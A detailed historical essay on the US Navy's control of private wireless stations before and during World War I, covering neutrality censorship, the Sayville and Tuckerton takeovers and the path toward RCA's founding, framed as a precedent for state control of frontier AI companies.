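# US Navy control of wireless in World War I, the founding of RCA, and what the settlement suggests for frontier AI

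## Wireless technology and its owners before 1914

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the US Navy took over or closed almost all the country's private radio stations. The Navy tried to keep control after the war, but Congress refused. In 1919 naval officers instead pressed General Electric and the British Marconi company into a deal that moved Marconi's American business into a new, American-owned firm, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA was a private company, but it existed because the government wanted Americans to control a strategic technology. A similar question now arises about how far a state should control, own or steer frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

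In this period "wireless", the older word for radio, mostly meant Morse code telegraphy between two points rather than broadcasting, and its main customers were ships. Aitken (1985) points out in *The Continuous Wave* that people in 1900 generally thought it a serious defect that anyone with a receiver could listen in.

### Spark and continuous waves

The first radio transmitters worked by making sparks. An induction coil or a bank of capacitors built up a high voltage across a small gap. When a spark jumped the gap, current surged back and forth in the circuit and the antenna gave off a short burst of radio waves. Each burst faded as its energy leaked out, and was commonly compared to the note of a struck bell. Engineers call this a damped wave. Sparks followed each other in quick succession, and the operator interrupted the stream with a key to form dots and dashes.

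Damping made spark stations interfere with each other. A wave that dies away is mathematically the sum of many steady waves, each at its own frequency. The antenna transmits all of them, and they disturb any receiver tuned to their frequencies. The faster the wave dies away, the wider the range of frequencies.

The usual measure of damping is the logarithmic decrement, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the height of one oscillation and the next. The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) set a ceiling of 0.2 for ordinary traffic. At that ceiling, each oscillation is about 82 percent as high as the one before it, and the burst shrinks to a hundredth of its starting height after 23 oscillations. The width of the signal, between the points where its power falls to half, is the frequency times the decrement divided by pi, or about 6 percent of the frequency. For a ship sending on 600 metres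 (500 kHz), that is about 32 kHz, three times the spacing between American AM broadcast channels today. A receiver close to a strong station would pick up the signal well outside those limits.

A continuous wave is a steady wave at one frequency. It concentrates the sender's power in a narrow signal, so the signal carries further and more stations can share the air. It can also carry a voice, while every attempt to send speech with a spark transmitter failed because the sparks were too noisy. The few engineers who argued for continuous waves around 1900 had telephony in mind from the start. They were gambling, because nobody had yet built a powerful continuous-wave transmitter and spark sets were improving every year.

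### The arc, the alternator and the tube

Aitken counts three methods of making continuous waves that were known by 1914. In the United States, a different company had the most control over each.

The Poulsen arc is named after the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen, who patented it in 1903. An electric arc is a sustained discharge between two electrodes. Unusually, the voltage across it falls as the current through it rises, which lets the arc sustain oscillations in a coil and capacitor connected across it. Poulsen burned his arc in a gas containing hydrogen, which helped raise the oscillations to radio frequencies. Cyril Elwell, a recent Stanford graduate, obtained the American rights in 1909, and his business became the Federal Telegraph Company of California.

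Federal made its name in a test at the Navy's new station at Arlington, Virginia, around the end of 1912. The Navy was trying out a 100-kilowatt spark transmitter from the inventor Reginald Fessenden's company, and Elwell persuaded officials to test a 30-kilowatt arc against it. They were so sure the arc would lose that they made Federal install it so that it could be removed without a trace. According to Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, the arc "practically overwhelmed" the bigger spark set. Howeth, a retired naval captain, tends to favour his old service, but the Navy's next purchase supports his account. It ordered an arc for the Panama Canal Zone and wrote the specifications so that only Federal could meet them.

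General Electric had the alternator, a rotating generator similar in principle to those in power stations, except that its current reversed direction tens of thousands of times a second. Fessenden had approached the company about such a machine in 1900, and the engineer Ernst Alexanderson developed it. Progress was slow. In 1914 the most powerful working model produced 2 kilowatts, and a 50-kilowatt machine was under construction at the company's works in Schenectady, New York. The proposed sale of a much larger version to Marconi later set off the events that led to RCA's founding in 1919.

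The vacuum tube was the newest of the three and was barely used outside the laboratory. John Ambrose Fleming, a British scientist, had invented a two-electrode tube in 1904 that could detect radio signals. Two years later the American inventor Lee de Forest added a third electrode. A small voltage on it controls a larger current through the tube, so the tube amplifies. Feeding part of the output back to the input makes the tube generate a continuous wave. AT&T, the telephone company, wanted amplifiers for calls across the continent. It bought the rights for that purpose in 1913 for $50,000, and in August 1914 paid another $90,000 for a non-exclusive licence in wireless telephony. But the Marconi interests owned Fleming's patent, so it was unclear who could lawfully make de Forest's tube.

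The American lead was greater in arcs than in alternators. German and French engineers had good alternators of their own, but nobody outside the United States knew how to build arcs of 60 kilowatts or more. The Marconi companies, the strongest in the world's radio business, had no high-power continuous-wave transmitter and were not developing one. British Marconi acquired rights to Poulsen's patent in 1914 but did not use them.

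### Four kinds of station

High-power stations used very long waves and could reach across an ocean. They were few and expensive, and they competed with the undersea telegraph cables. Coastal stations had a shorter range and exchanged messages with stations aboard ships. Ship and coastal traffic was the bulk of the business, and from 1911 the law guaranteed it customers. The ship acts, as printed in the Department of Commerce's *Radio Communication Laws of the United States and the International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1914), barred a steamer with fifty or more people aboard from leaving an American port without a set that reached at least 100 miles, unless it was on a run of less than 200 miles. Amendments in 1912 also required two operators, though a cargo steamer could instead carry one operator and a crew member able to recognise a distress call.

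Amateurs built sets at home, and by 1902 there were enough of them to trouble the professionals in the big cities. The 1912 Act limited amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less and to one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. It required commercial stations to stay at or below 600 metres or above 1,600, and reserved the band in between for the government.

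### The companies

The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi) began in 1899 as the US affiliate of British Marconi. It leased a wireless service and would not sell equipment. Shipowners got a set and a Marconi operator under a contract that forbade exchanging messages with any other maker's apparatus. In December 1899, according to earlyradiohistory.us, the company told the US Navy that it too could lease but not buy. The strategy made commercial sense because a ship with a rival's set could not communicate with Marconi's shore stations. But it antagonized the Navy, which wanted to own its equipment and mix parts from different suppliers.

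For a decade the strategy did not give American Marconi control of its home market. Around 1908, only 83 of 188 American merchant ships with radio had Marconi contracts. The largest American company was United Wireless, whose managers were more interested in selling shares than in sending telegrams. Its president, Christopher Columbus Wilson, went to prison for fraud. In 1912 United stopped contesting a Marconi patent suit and handed over its business, which the Wall Street Journal's *United Wireless Arrangements* (1912) put at about 500 ship stations and 70 on land. A few months later Ocean Wireless News' *Of Interest to Wireless Shareholders* (1912) credited American Marconi with nearly all of the country's radio business, though the magazine plainly favoured the company. It also described plans for a high-power station near Belmar, New Jersey, to work with London, and another at San Francisco.

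American Marconi owed its dominance to its patents and a rival's collapse, and little to better technology. Howeth judges that the company lagged in research and that its equipment was quickly going out of date. Its competitors were weak in other ways. Federal had the best transmitter but was a small company, and Marconi was suing it for patent infringement. Neither General Electric, a machine builder, nor AT&T, a telephone company, operated a commercial radio service. Fessenden's firm, the National Electric Signaling Company, was in receivership. Telefunken, a German company formed in 1903 on the Kaiser's orders to counter Marconi, had an American subsidiary.

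Aitken lays part of the blame for this on the Navy. It could have built up an American rival to Marconi, as the German government had done with Telefunken. Instead it spread its orders among many small suppliers, showed little respect for their patents, and ran coastal stations that carried ships' messages free, which took traffic from private firms. His criticism seems fair in general but less so for Fessenden's company, one of the supposed victims. By Howeth's account, the Navy gave that company about three quarters of its radio orders for two years after 1909, and the big transmitter at the centre of the contract never met the specifications.

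### British cables

Distrust of Marconi had a lot to do with undersea telegraph cables, most of which British owners held by 1914. British capital also controlled the supply of gutta-percha, a natural plastic from Malaya and Borneo that was indispensable for insulating cables on the sea bed. The largest cable manufacturer was British. Most of the privately owned network belonged to a group of British companies under Sir John Denison-Pender. These companies had close financial ties to the manufacturer and the gutta-percha suppliers. In many places they also had exclusive landing rights, so competitors could not bring a cable ashore.

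Whoever controlled the point where a cable landed could read the messages, delay them, garble them or stop them. This rarely happened in peacetime, but the Allies cut most of Germany's cables to the outside world within hours of the declaration of war in 1914. American firms then found their own messages in British hands. Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, admitted to a Senate subcommittee in 1921 that his company had handed over all its telegrams into and out of Britain. British naval intelligence collected the sacks every day and returned them after keeping them overnight. The British had assured Carlton that the sacks were not opened, though Aitken wonders whether he could have believed it. American merchants complained that their messages had reached British competitors. The British government denied this, and conclusive proof was hard to find. Walter Rogers, who advised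 President Wilson on communications, noted that a rival could profit just from knowing that two firms were in touch, without reading their messages.

Most of this resentment dates from the war, but naval officers had compared Marconi with the British cables years earlier. In December 1901 Commander F. M. Barber, a retired officer, warned the Navy that a Marconi monopoly would be "worse than the English submarine cable monopoly which all Europe is groaning under". Americans assumed that the company was an arm of the British government, though its managers had never regarded it as one and saw themselves as builders of a world system.

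### The Navy's case for control

The Navy's campaign for radio regulation began over interference. In January 1902 its Bureau of Equipment asked the government to regulate all radio stations before private interests became too entrenched to allow it. That same year, Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home from a visit to the United States, tried to radio his thanks to President Theodore Roosevelt. The Marconi station at Nantucket refused the message because the ship had a German set, and the refusal became a celebrated grievance among Marconi's critics. The German government responded by calling an international conference, which met in Berlin in 1903.

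Meanwhile, the Navy, the Army and the Weather Bureau often competed for the same headlands for their wireless stations. In a 1904 paper that Howeth reproduces, the Navy's General Board, under Admiral George Dewey, argued that the Navy should run all the government's coastal stations. The Board reasoned that a telegraph or telephone was always available on land, while a ship out of sight of shore had only radio. It also argued that the Navy would have to man the coastal stations in wartime, and could not do that well with people who had not worked them in peacetime.

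The General Board stopped there, however. It thought it unwise for the government to run all commercial wireless on the coasts, or for a military branch to control a growing industry directly. It thought a civilian department should license the private companies. From 1916 on, the Navy would ask for more control than the Board had recommended.

Roosevelt gave the dispute to a committee of five, the Inter-Departmental Board on Wireless Telegraphy (1905), better known as the Roosevelt Board. Three members were naval officers, one was the Army's chief signal officer and one came from the Weather Bureau. They met in July 1904 and agreed within a week. The Navy, which already had 20 shore stations, would build a complete coastal system and take over the Weather Bureau's coastal sets, while the Army could keep what it needed for its posts. Naval stations would carry ships' messages free wherever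 they did not compete with a commercial station. Private stations would need licences from the Department of Commerce and Labor, which the Board chose expressly to prevent "monopolies or trusts" from controlling the technology. Roosevelt approved the report on July 29. The parts about government stations took effect at once, but licensing required an act of Congress, which took eight years.

The companies fought it. American Marconi complained of government competition and of the Navy's use of German equipment, which it said infringed its patents. Fessenden's company told Roosevelt that its inventions had already solved interference and that a licensing law would amount to confiscation. It also argued that the government would surely seize the radio stations in a war, as it would seize the cables, so radio needed no more control in peacetime than cables did. The Navy answered that interference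 did damage in peacetime too. In 1906, for example, interference from radio traffic around Boston was so bad that a torpedo boat had to carry messages out to Roosevelt on the presidential yacht.

After that incident Admiral Robley Evans, who had chaired the Roosevelt Board, went further than the Board and recommended naval control of every coastal station, including private ones. The Bureau of Equipment disagreed. According to Howeth, it expected ship traffic to support only one company in the long run, and thought the Navy could then reach an agreement with that company. This idea resembled the arrangement the Navy helped make in 1919.

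### The Radio Act of 1912

Foreign governments did more than the Navy to move Congress. In 1906 a second Berlin conference agreed that coastal stations and ships must exchange messages whatever their equipment. The American delegates were among the rule's strongest supporters, but the Senate left the treaty unratified for over five years. In November 1911 Lieutenant Commander David Todd, the head of the Navy's radio division, complained that on the American air there was "no law, nor order". The Senate gave way and ratified the treaty in April 1912, after the other powers withdrew their invitation to the next conference, in London. The treaty then needed a statute to carry it out. Howeth points out that the Senate committee had already reported the bill when the *Titanic* sank that same month. Many accounts credit the disaster for the law, and it did make the bill's passage certain.

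The Act became law on August 13, 1912. It required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor for interstate, international and ship radio. Only American citizens and companies incorporated in the United States could hold licences, and American Marconi met this requirement. Government stations needed no licence.

Every licence had to include the condition that mattered most in 1917, which allowed the President, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", to close any station and have its apparatus removed, or to authorise any government department to use or control it, "upon just compensation to the owners". In 1904 a naval bureau chief had assumed that the government could take private stations in wartime only under martial law, and that it would have to pay considerable damages. Under the Act the government still had to pay, but owners accepted the possibility of closure or takeover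 when they took out a licence.

The clause did not define "public peril", set a date for returning stations to their owners, or give a method for calculating compensation. It did not name the Navy, although the Navy was the only department with a large radio service of its own. It also did not require a declaration of war, so a president who saw a public peril could use it in peacetime.

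## German-owned stations under American neutrality, 1914 to 1917

Germany's direct cable to the United States, which ran through the Azores, opened in 1900 after ten years of negotiations had failed to win landing rights from Britain (Tworek (2016), *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*). When British ships cut Germany's Atlantic cables in August 1914, two radio stations on the American coast became its main direct link to the United States. Sayville, on Long Island, communicated with Nauen, near Berlin, and Tuckerton, in New Jersey, communicated with Eilvese, near Hanover. The German Foreign Office called wireless "the only independent and uncontrolled medium" left between the two countries, in a note that the American ambassador forwarded to Washington (Gerard (1914), *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*).

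American Marconi also had high-power stations, but the British government banned traffic between them and British Marconi's stations for the duration of the war. The Allies had their cables and did not need the wireless link. This explanation comes from *Keeping the Stars and Stripes in the Ether* by Stanford Hooper, a naval officer who later ran the Navy's radio division and had a large part in founding RCA.

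The German note also denied that the government had any connection, "directly or indirectly", with Sayville or Tuckerton. That was hard to believe. Telefunken, which had a share in Sayville's owner, had drawn 70 to 80 percent of its early revenue from government contracts, according to Tworek. And on August 4, 1914, an American newspaper reported word from Germany that the government there had seized the towers at Nauen and Hanover, which put the German end of both links under state control (Utah Digital Newspapers' *Wireless Tower to Be Closed*).

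### Wilson's order and the naval censors

On August 5, 1914, President Wilson prohibited every radio station under American jurisdiction from handling "messages of an unneutral nature" or giving any belligerent an unneutral service. The order put Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels in charge of enforcement. Wilson (1914) claimed "authority vested in me to establish regulations on the subject" but did not name the law that gave him this authority.

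Daniels gave the job to the superintendent of the Naval Radio Service, who put censors into Sayville and several other coastal stations. The censors' first instructions banned all messages in code or cipher between American stations and a belligerent's, whether sent directly or relayed through another neutral country. They also banned any news of a belligerent's forces, even in plain language.

The ban on code hurt Germany far more than Britain, which could still send code by cable. The German-American Chamber of Commerce in New York complained within three days that the British and French cables were not censored, as The Public's *The U.S. and the European War* (1914) reported. The State Department did not give its considered answer until January 1916, in a letter that QST's *Wireless Censorship* (1917) reprinted. Its first reason was that a belligerent with a strong navy could cut a cable,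 so stopping cable traffic was the belligerent's responsibility, whereas nobody could cut a radio link. The more important reason was that a warship at sea could pick up a radio message directly. If the message contained orders or the position of an enemy ship, the neutral country would become a base for naval operations.

The second reason describes a real difference between the two technologies, but it only weakly justifies the result, because an agent in New York could cable a ship's position to London and the Admiralty could radio it to a cruiser soon afterwards. The policy was defensible as a rule about what happened on American soil, but it favoured the side that had the cables.

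The US government soon relaxed its restrictions on coded wireless messages. In August the Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, considered letting the Sayville station send messages in cipher if an American official was told the contents in confidence. On September 3 he announced that all belligerents could use code by wireless, provided the censors held copies of the code books.

### American Marconi and the Siasconset closure

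Every operating company accepted the censorship except American Marconi. Its president, John W. Griggs, was a former US Attorney General, and on August 12 he asked Daniels what law allowed the censorship. Daniels offered to discuss the matter before the Attorney General, but Griggs declined and sent a legal brief instead. *The Censorship of Messages* (The Wireless Age, 1914) printed the brief in full.

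Griggs argued that no statute, treaty or rule of international law stopped a private American company from sending messages to a country at war. Americans were free to sell arms to the belligerents, and the telegraph, cable and mail services all dealt with them. He conceded that a station run by a belligerent on American soil would raise "a different question", which set his own company apart from the Germans. He also argued that even if some messages were illegal, the government could only prosecute the sender afterwards. He compared inspecting every message in advance to putting a censor in every newspaper office to look for libels, where the censor would act as a court from which nobody could appeal.

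A test came on September 2, when the British cruiser *Suffolk* radioed the Marconi station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, with a message for a private individual in New York. It asked him to be off Sandy Hook, two miles south of the Ambrose Channel lighthouse, at eleven the next morning with supplies and newspapers. The station forwarded the message without referring it to the censor, who sent a copy to Washington. The Navy called this an unneutral act, demanded an explanation and threatened to close the station.

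Griggs replied on September 9 that the radio treaties obliged the company to forward the message. He added that the 1912 Act gave the Department of Commerce, not the Navy, supervision of radio, so only Commerce could close a station, by revoking its licence for cause. He also accused the censor of breaking the law, because the Act made it a crime to disclose a message to anyone but the addressee without proper authority. The letter appears in The Wireless Age's *The Censorship Situation* (1914).

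Griggs had a strong case that Congress had not given the Navy a general power to censor. His argument about closure was weaker because the company's own licence contained an emergency clause. It was unclear, however, whether a war between other countries counted as a "public peril" in the United States.

No court answered the question. American Marconi sought an injunction against the Navy, but the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and the company did not appeal. The Navy ordered Siasconset closed on September 24. Howeth places the suit before the closure, but according to a press report from Nantucket on the day the station shut down, the company was still only threatening to sue (Utah Digital Newspapers' *Marconi Station Closed by U. S*). In the same report, administration officials defended the closure by citing the President's powers as commander in chief, and the Attorney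 General was considering whether a court could enjoin a president at all.

Siasconset stayed shut for nearly four months, until January 16, 1915. Griggs had warned that closing it would endanger ships in distress. The company sent two operators to its station at South Wellfleet on Cape Cod, which was to handle Siasconset's business in the meantime.

Howeth writes that no commercial company violated neutrality after the *Suffolk* affair. This seems wrong, or at least the government thought otherwise at the time. In October 1914 the government ordered American Marconi's Honolulu station to close over a message reporting that the German gunboat *Geier* was in port, according to a newspaper item in *U.S. Orders Closing of Honolulu Marconi Station, 1914* (2014).

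### Tuckerton

Germany could be allowed to use code only at a station where the Navy could check every message. On September 5, 1914, Wilson signed a second order, directing the government to take over one or more of the high-power stations able to reach Europe. The order relied on the 1912 Act. The official summary in the Monthly Catalog's *Radiotelegraphy* describes the stations as "used or controlled" by the government, which echoes the Act's emergency clause. Because the country was at peace, the takeover fit that clause only if "public peril" was read broadly.

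The Navy chose Tuckerton, whose ownership was unclear. The German Foreign Office named the owner as HOMAG, the company that owned Eilvese and made high-frequency machines. Hooper wrote that a German firm was still building the station when war broke out, "ostensibly" for a French concern. The Navy's engineering history listed Tuckerton as "Foreign-owned, other than German" (Navy Radio's *Engineering Bureau WWI*). Because both German and French interests were involved, the Navy could not simply hand over the profits. It paid HOMAG's costs for maintaining the station and held the rest of the income in trust until the ownership was settled.

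Daniels gave the officer in charge sixteen instructions, which the government circulated to foreign diplomats in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Representatives of Foreign Governments* (1914). The main ones were these:

- The station could exchange messages only with shore stations in Europe and the United Kingdom.
- Official messages went first and could be in code if American officials had the key.
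- Private and press messages had to be in plain language, with a limit of 25 words including the address and signature.
- Anything in a foreign language needed an English translation that satisfied the censors.
- Censors would paraphrase messages where necessary to keep them neutral, and had to countersign every one before it went out or reached its addressee.

Paraphrasing was a defence against hidden codes. If two correspondents had agreed that a certain phrase in an ordinary business telegram had a secret meaning, a censor who reworded the telegram would probably remove the phrase without having to know it was a code.

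Under the procedure, the German embassy had to let the American government read its secret messages. Robert Lansing, the State Department's legal counsellor, told the embassy to send him the key to any cipher along with the plain text in English. Replies from Germany would also come through the Department (Lansing, in *The Counselor for the Department of State to the Counselor*). Daniels's instructions promised that the code books and messages would stay confidential.

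Accounts differ on who worked at the station. The Navy told foreign governments that only American citizens would operate it, but according to the local history *Tuckerton, NJ*, HOMAG's German employees ran it until 1917. Since HOMAG kept the maintenance contract, the most likely explanation is that Germans maintained the machinery while Americans handled the messages.

Tuckerton was open to any European shore station but communicated only with Eilvese. Between October 27, 1914 and June 30, 1915, it sent 13,789 paid messages, about 56 a day, at 25 cents a word and earned a net income of $38,929.47. On January 1, 1915, the Navy relaxed the rules for ordinary business and personal messages elsewhere because it could now require all doubtful messages to go through Tuckerton.

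### Sayville

Sayville remained in private hands for another ten months, with a censor on the premises. In the spring of 1915 its owner, the Atlantic Communication Company, began raising the station's power from 35 to 100 kilowatts after having trouble with static the previous summer.

The British Embassy objected in a memorandum that reached the State Department on June 12, pointing out that the machinery was German and had come through Holland since the war began. German experts had come over to supervise the work, among them the physicists Ferdinand Braun and Jonathan Zenneck, who had just served in the German army. The embassy cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which barred a belligerent from building a radio station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. The German government had argued the year before that the rule did not cover commercial stations open to the public,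 and that it did not apply anyway because Britain had never ratified the convention.

The new equipment needed a new licence, which gave the American government its legal ground. The Department of Commerce refused the licence because the Atlantic company belonged to Telefunken and the station would communicate with other stations controlled by the German government. *The Quenching of Sayville*, in The Wireless Age, quotes the decision that licensing a station built since the war began, with German apparatus and under German ownership, "would be an unneutral act".

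This was a stricter test than Congress had written. The 1912 Act required only American incorporation, and a federal judge, Mayer, later described Atlantic as "an American corporation". The Department instead judged the company by its foreign parent. Similar reasoning could have caused trouble for American Marconi, though the Department had no reason to apply it to that company in 1915.

Refusing a licence could only have shut down the new plant at Sayville. Instead, the Navy took over the station on July 9, 1915, and ran it under the same conditions as Tuckerton, as Wilson's order of September 1914 already allowed. (Other accounts date the takeover to July 7 or 8, and a State Department footnote dates it to early August.) Nobody disputed who owned Sayville, so the Navy let the Atlantic company keep the revenue. The company did the bookkeeping and sent the Navy copies of every message.

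### Charles Apgar's recordings

Ten days after the takeover, New York newspapers gave a more dramatic reason for it. They reported that the Secret Service, with help from an amateur named Charles Apgar in Westfield, New Jersey, had found a "definite probability" of unneutral messages. Apgar had worked out how to record radio signals on phonograph wax cylinders. For fourteen nights in a row he recorded everything Sayville sent from about eleven o'clock, and each morning he gave the Secret Service a transcript to compare with the texts the censors had approved.

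Sceptics objected at the time that the cylinders had reached Washington only after the Navy took over the station. Apgar answered that his transcripts had arrived within hours of each transmission, which is plausible. Karl Frank, who ran Sayville, said that recording radio on a cylinder was physically impossible, and he was certainly wrong.

It is much less clear what the recordings proved. Comparing them with the approved text could reveal an added word or an odd repetition, but not what an approved order for cotton meant to its recipient. The Secret Service kept its findings secret. The Appendix's *The Invention of Wireless Cryptography* states that the cylinders exposed instructions to German submarines, but it quotes none. Its examples of hidden signalling, such as slightly longer gaps between dots and dashes, come from speculation in a hobby magazine.

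There are other reasons to doubt that Sayville directed attacks on ships. Frank argued that its waves, 8,000 to 10,000 metres long, were far longer than submarines' equipment could use. Critics replied, correctly, that Nauen could relay a message on another wavelength, but in that case Sayville was not commanding submarines directly. The Navy also went on exchanging messages with Nauen for another 21 months while the German-owned company collected the money. A government with proof that the company had been directing attacks would hardly have allowed this. Apgar's work may well have increased official suspicion, but the refusal of the licence was based on German ownership, not on Apgar's work.

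The Wireless Age (1914), the magazine that championed Apgar, had absorbed the *Marconigraph*, a Marconi publication, according to its masthead. Its publishers therefore had good reason to welcome Telefunken's embarrassment.

### After April 1917

From mid-1916 the German government subsidised a plan for large stations in other neutral countries. By late 1917, Tworek found, it had settled on Mexico, China, the Dutch East Indies and somewhere in South America. Germany had already lost its American stations. When the United States declared war in April 1917, the Navy seized Sayville and Tuckerton along with most of the country's other private stations. The Germans still at Tuckerton became prisoners.

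The government took longer to acquire legal title to the stations. Congress created the office of Alien Property Custodian in October 1917 to take charge of enemy property, and the Custodian seized both stations while the Navy continued to run them. The message files the Navy had kept to protect American neutrality now helped the government find German assets. One message led the Custodian to $10 million worth of ships and another helped secure Sayville, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). The government also invested a large sum from the stations' prewar receipts in Liberty bonds, which financed the American war effort. The German agent protested, and by December 1918 was in an internment camp.

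The stations were of mixed value to the Navy, their new owner. A wartime naval operator recalled in InfoAge's *The Naval Period* that the Navy never got Tuckerton's German transmitter to work satisfactorily.

German radio patents were a more lasting gain. A 1910 law let patent owners sue for reasonable compensation when the government used their inventions without a licence, but they kept their patents. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let the government license Americans to use enemy patents, and an amendment of November 1918 allowed the Custodian to seize the patents outright. The Navy acquired German radio patents, including Telefunken's, from the Custodian and licensed them to American manufacturers after the war.

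## The Navy takes over private radio, April 1917 to the armistice

On April 6, 1917, the day Congress declared war on Germany, President Wilson ordered the takeover or closure of the country's private radio stations (U.S. State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917).

In the first two paragraphs, Wilson gave as his reasons that the country was at war and that the government had to operate some stations and close others to fight the war properly. In the third, he cited the Radio Act of 1912 as his authority, whereas his neutrality order of August 1914 had cited no law.

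The third paragraph also divided the stations into two groups. The government "shall" take over those "required for naval communications" and use them "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and it "may" close all the others. The only test was whether a station was required for naval communications, so the order made no provision for one that was useful to the Army or to commerce but not to the Navy.

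The fourth paragraph of Wilson's order left enforcement to Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who therefore decided which stations the Navy required. The last paragraph put the order into effect at once. Wilson set no date for returning the stations and did not mention payment, although the 1912 Act entitled owners to just compensation.

In a draft to Wilson dated March 30 and marked "Do not send", Daniels had recommended that Congress provide for wartime operation and also for buying stations permanently (Daniels, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*). The order gave him only wartime control.

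On April 16 Daniels suspended all licences for shore stations for the duration of the war and ordered every station that the government did not operate to close, including those that only received. A station counted as closed only once its owner had lowered, coiled and sealed the antenna, broken the ground connection, and dismantled and packed away the apparatus. Owners who failed to comply would lose their equipment, and anyone who kept operating would be suspected of being an enemy alien. The order also covered amateurs, and QST's *War!* (1917) carried their official notice. White notes in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* that private citizens could not lawfully have even a working receiver until the restrictions ended in 1919.

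Wilson reissued the takeover order on April 30, this time relying on the Constitution and the joint resolution declaring war as well as the 1912 Act. The American Presidency Project lists this version as Executive Order 2605A. The American Journal of International Law reprinted it as *Executive Order Assuming Control of Radio Communication* (1918), with a footnote placing the new words in the third paragraph. The summary in the Monthly Catalog's *Radio stations* mentions removing apparatus from closed stations, which the April 6 text did not, so it probably describes the reissue.

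Two reasons for the change seem likely. The emergency clause of the 1912 Act was a condition of each station's licence, which made it a doubtful basis for closing sets that had no licence, such as receivers. And on April 28 Wilson had imposed censorship on the telegraph, telephone and cable companies. The 1912 Act did not cover those companies, so he based *Executive Order No. 2604* (U.S. State Department, 1917) on the Constitution and the war resolution. Government lawyers probably made the radio order match two days later.

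The government at first controlled cables much less tightly than radio. Cable companies kept running their own lines under naval censorship, while radio companies lost all use of their stations.

### Stations, operators and messages

American Marconi did not resist this time. In February 1917 it had offered the government the use of its whole organisation, plant and workshops in an emergency, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Marconi Company's Offer* (1917).

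The Navy took over and operated 59 commercial stations, according to *The United States Naval Communication Service* (1919) by Captain Bryant, the service's acting director. The Navy had 55 stations of its own in January 1917 and built 67 more on land during the war. A November 1917 report to Daniels, *Captain William V. Pratt, Acting Chief of Naval Operations*, put the number of commercial stations at 53, so the Navy either did not acquire all 59 at once or counted them differently at first.

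Most of these must have been coastal stations. *Radio Telegraphy*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's engineering history, lists only eight large private stations that the Navy seized, compared with five it already had. Two of the eight were Sayville and Tuckerton, which naval officers had been running since the neutrality years. The other six belonged to Federal Telegraph and American Marconi. Only one of those six, Marconi's station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, was for transatlantic work.

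It is unclear how much rent the Navy paid for the stations. Rent matters less for two of the biggest owners, because the Navy later bought stations from them. It bought Federal's stations and patents for $1.6 million in May 1918, and American Marconi's coastal stations just after the armistice.

The Navy started 1917 with 1,031 radio operators. Amateurs soon joined the Army and Navy, but the Navy still had to train most of its operators from scratch. Its school at Harvard had 350 students in June 1917 and 3,400 at the armistice, when about 200 were graduating every week. About 7,000 people finished the course, according to Bryant. Many must have gone to sea, because the Navy also supplied operators for American merchant ships. For engineering, the Navy relied on the staff of existing companies because it had decided that building a large enough organisation of its own would take too long.

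The Navy had carried commercial messages since 1912, and the Navy Department's *Commercial Traffic Regulations* (1915) set out how operators should charge for private radiograms and pass them on. After April 1917 the Navy was the country's only provider of commercial radio service, but it had little such business. Merchant ships could transmit only in an emergency, because a signal might give away their position. Until April 1919 the Navy allowed no personal messages in its traffic with foreign ships, and all but one of the Allied countries waived shore charges for each other's vessels. Commercial revenue was small for a national monopoly. The New York Herald reported that the traffic earned the Treasury "thousands of dollars" during the war.

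### A single network

Common control helped the Navy most in communicating with ships. To reach vessels that could not safely answer, shore stations sent orders and warnings at fixed hours on known wavelengths. Every merchant ship listened at those hours, and naval vessels listened around the clock. Bryant says that fifty or sixty messages often went out at the same time, to different classes of ship, without confusion. Competing companies, each with its own shore stations and customers, would have found this hard to arrange. Howeth (1963), in *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I*, credits the British with teaching this method to the American fleet.

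The Navy connected its eight coastal stations around New York by wire to a control room at 44 Whitehall Street in Manhattan. Each operator there listened on one wavelength and could transmit through any of the eight stations by plugging in a cord, as at a telephone exchange. A supervisor monitored all the wavelengths and shifted traffic to prevent interference. When a ship called for help, the staff could silence every station in the district at once. The system gave the Navy a practical remedy for interference and jammed distress calls, which had been its main complaint about private radio since 1902.

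Some of Bryant's other claims are weaker. He was speaking in October 1919, when the Navy was losing control of commercial radio, and in the same lecture he called for a central agency to regulate it. He suggested that German submarines off the American coast had stopped using their radios because the Navy's shore stations could find the direction of a signal. But according to the U.S. Navy engineering history, the Navy chose sites for direction-finding stations only in June 1918 and finished none before the armistice. A few earlier, experimental stations may have been working, but they could hardly have been the "comprehensive system" he described.

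The wider naval network also depended heavily on private wires. Messages sent from the Navy Department rose from about 125,000 in the year before the war to about a million between April 1918 and April 1919. In roughly the year to October 1919, the service handled 71 million words by Bryant's figures, three quarters of them over lines leased from the Western Union and Postal telegraph companies. High-power radio carried 23 percent and coastal radio about 2 percent.

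### New Brunswick and the Atlantic

Transatlantic radio was mainly a backup in case German submarines cut the cables, and in 1917 it was a poor one. Allied officers meeting that October chose New Brunswick, Sayville, Tuckerton and a new naval station at Annapolis, Maryland, to transmit to Europe. Annapolis was unfinished, and none of the other three could get through reliably at all hours and seasons. In Europe, only the station at Lyons communicated satisfactorily with the United States. The two sides of the Atlantic had to take turns, each sending for part of the day. Winter storms then wrecked the antennas at nearly all the American stations.

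By the armistice all four were transmitting continuously. Since July 1918 the Navy had keyed them from a single office in Washington, while a station at Bar Harbor, Maine, where static was remarkably low, did much of the receiving. Bryant thought the system could have handled all the government's traffic with Europe if the cables had failed, but the Germans never forced the Navy to try.

The engineering history calls New Brunswick the best station the Navy operated during the war. The station was receiving new equipment when the Navy took it over, and a temporary installation did useful work in the winter of 1917 to 1918. General Electric's 200-kilowatt Alexanderson alternator went into regular service there in September 1918. The history calls the alternator the most efficient high-power transmitter produced up to that time.

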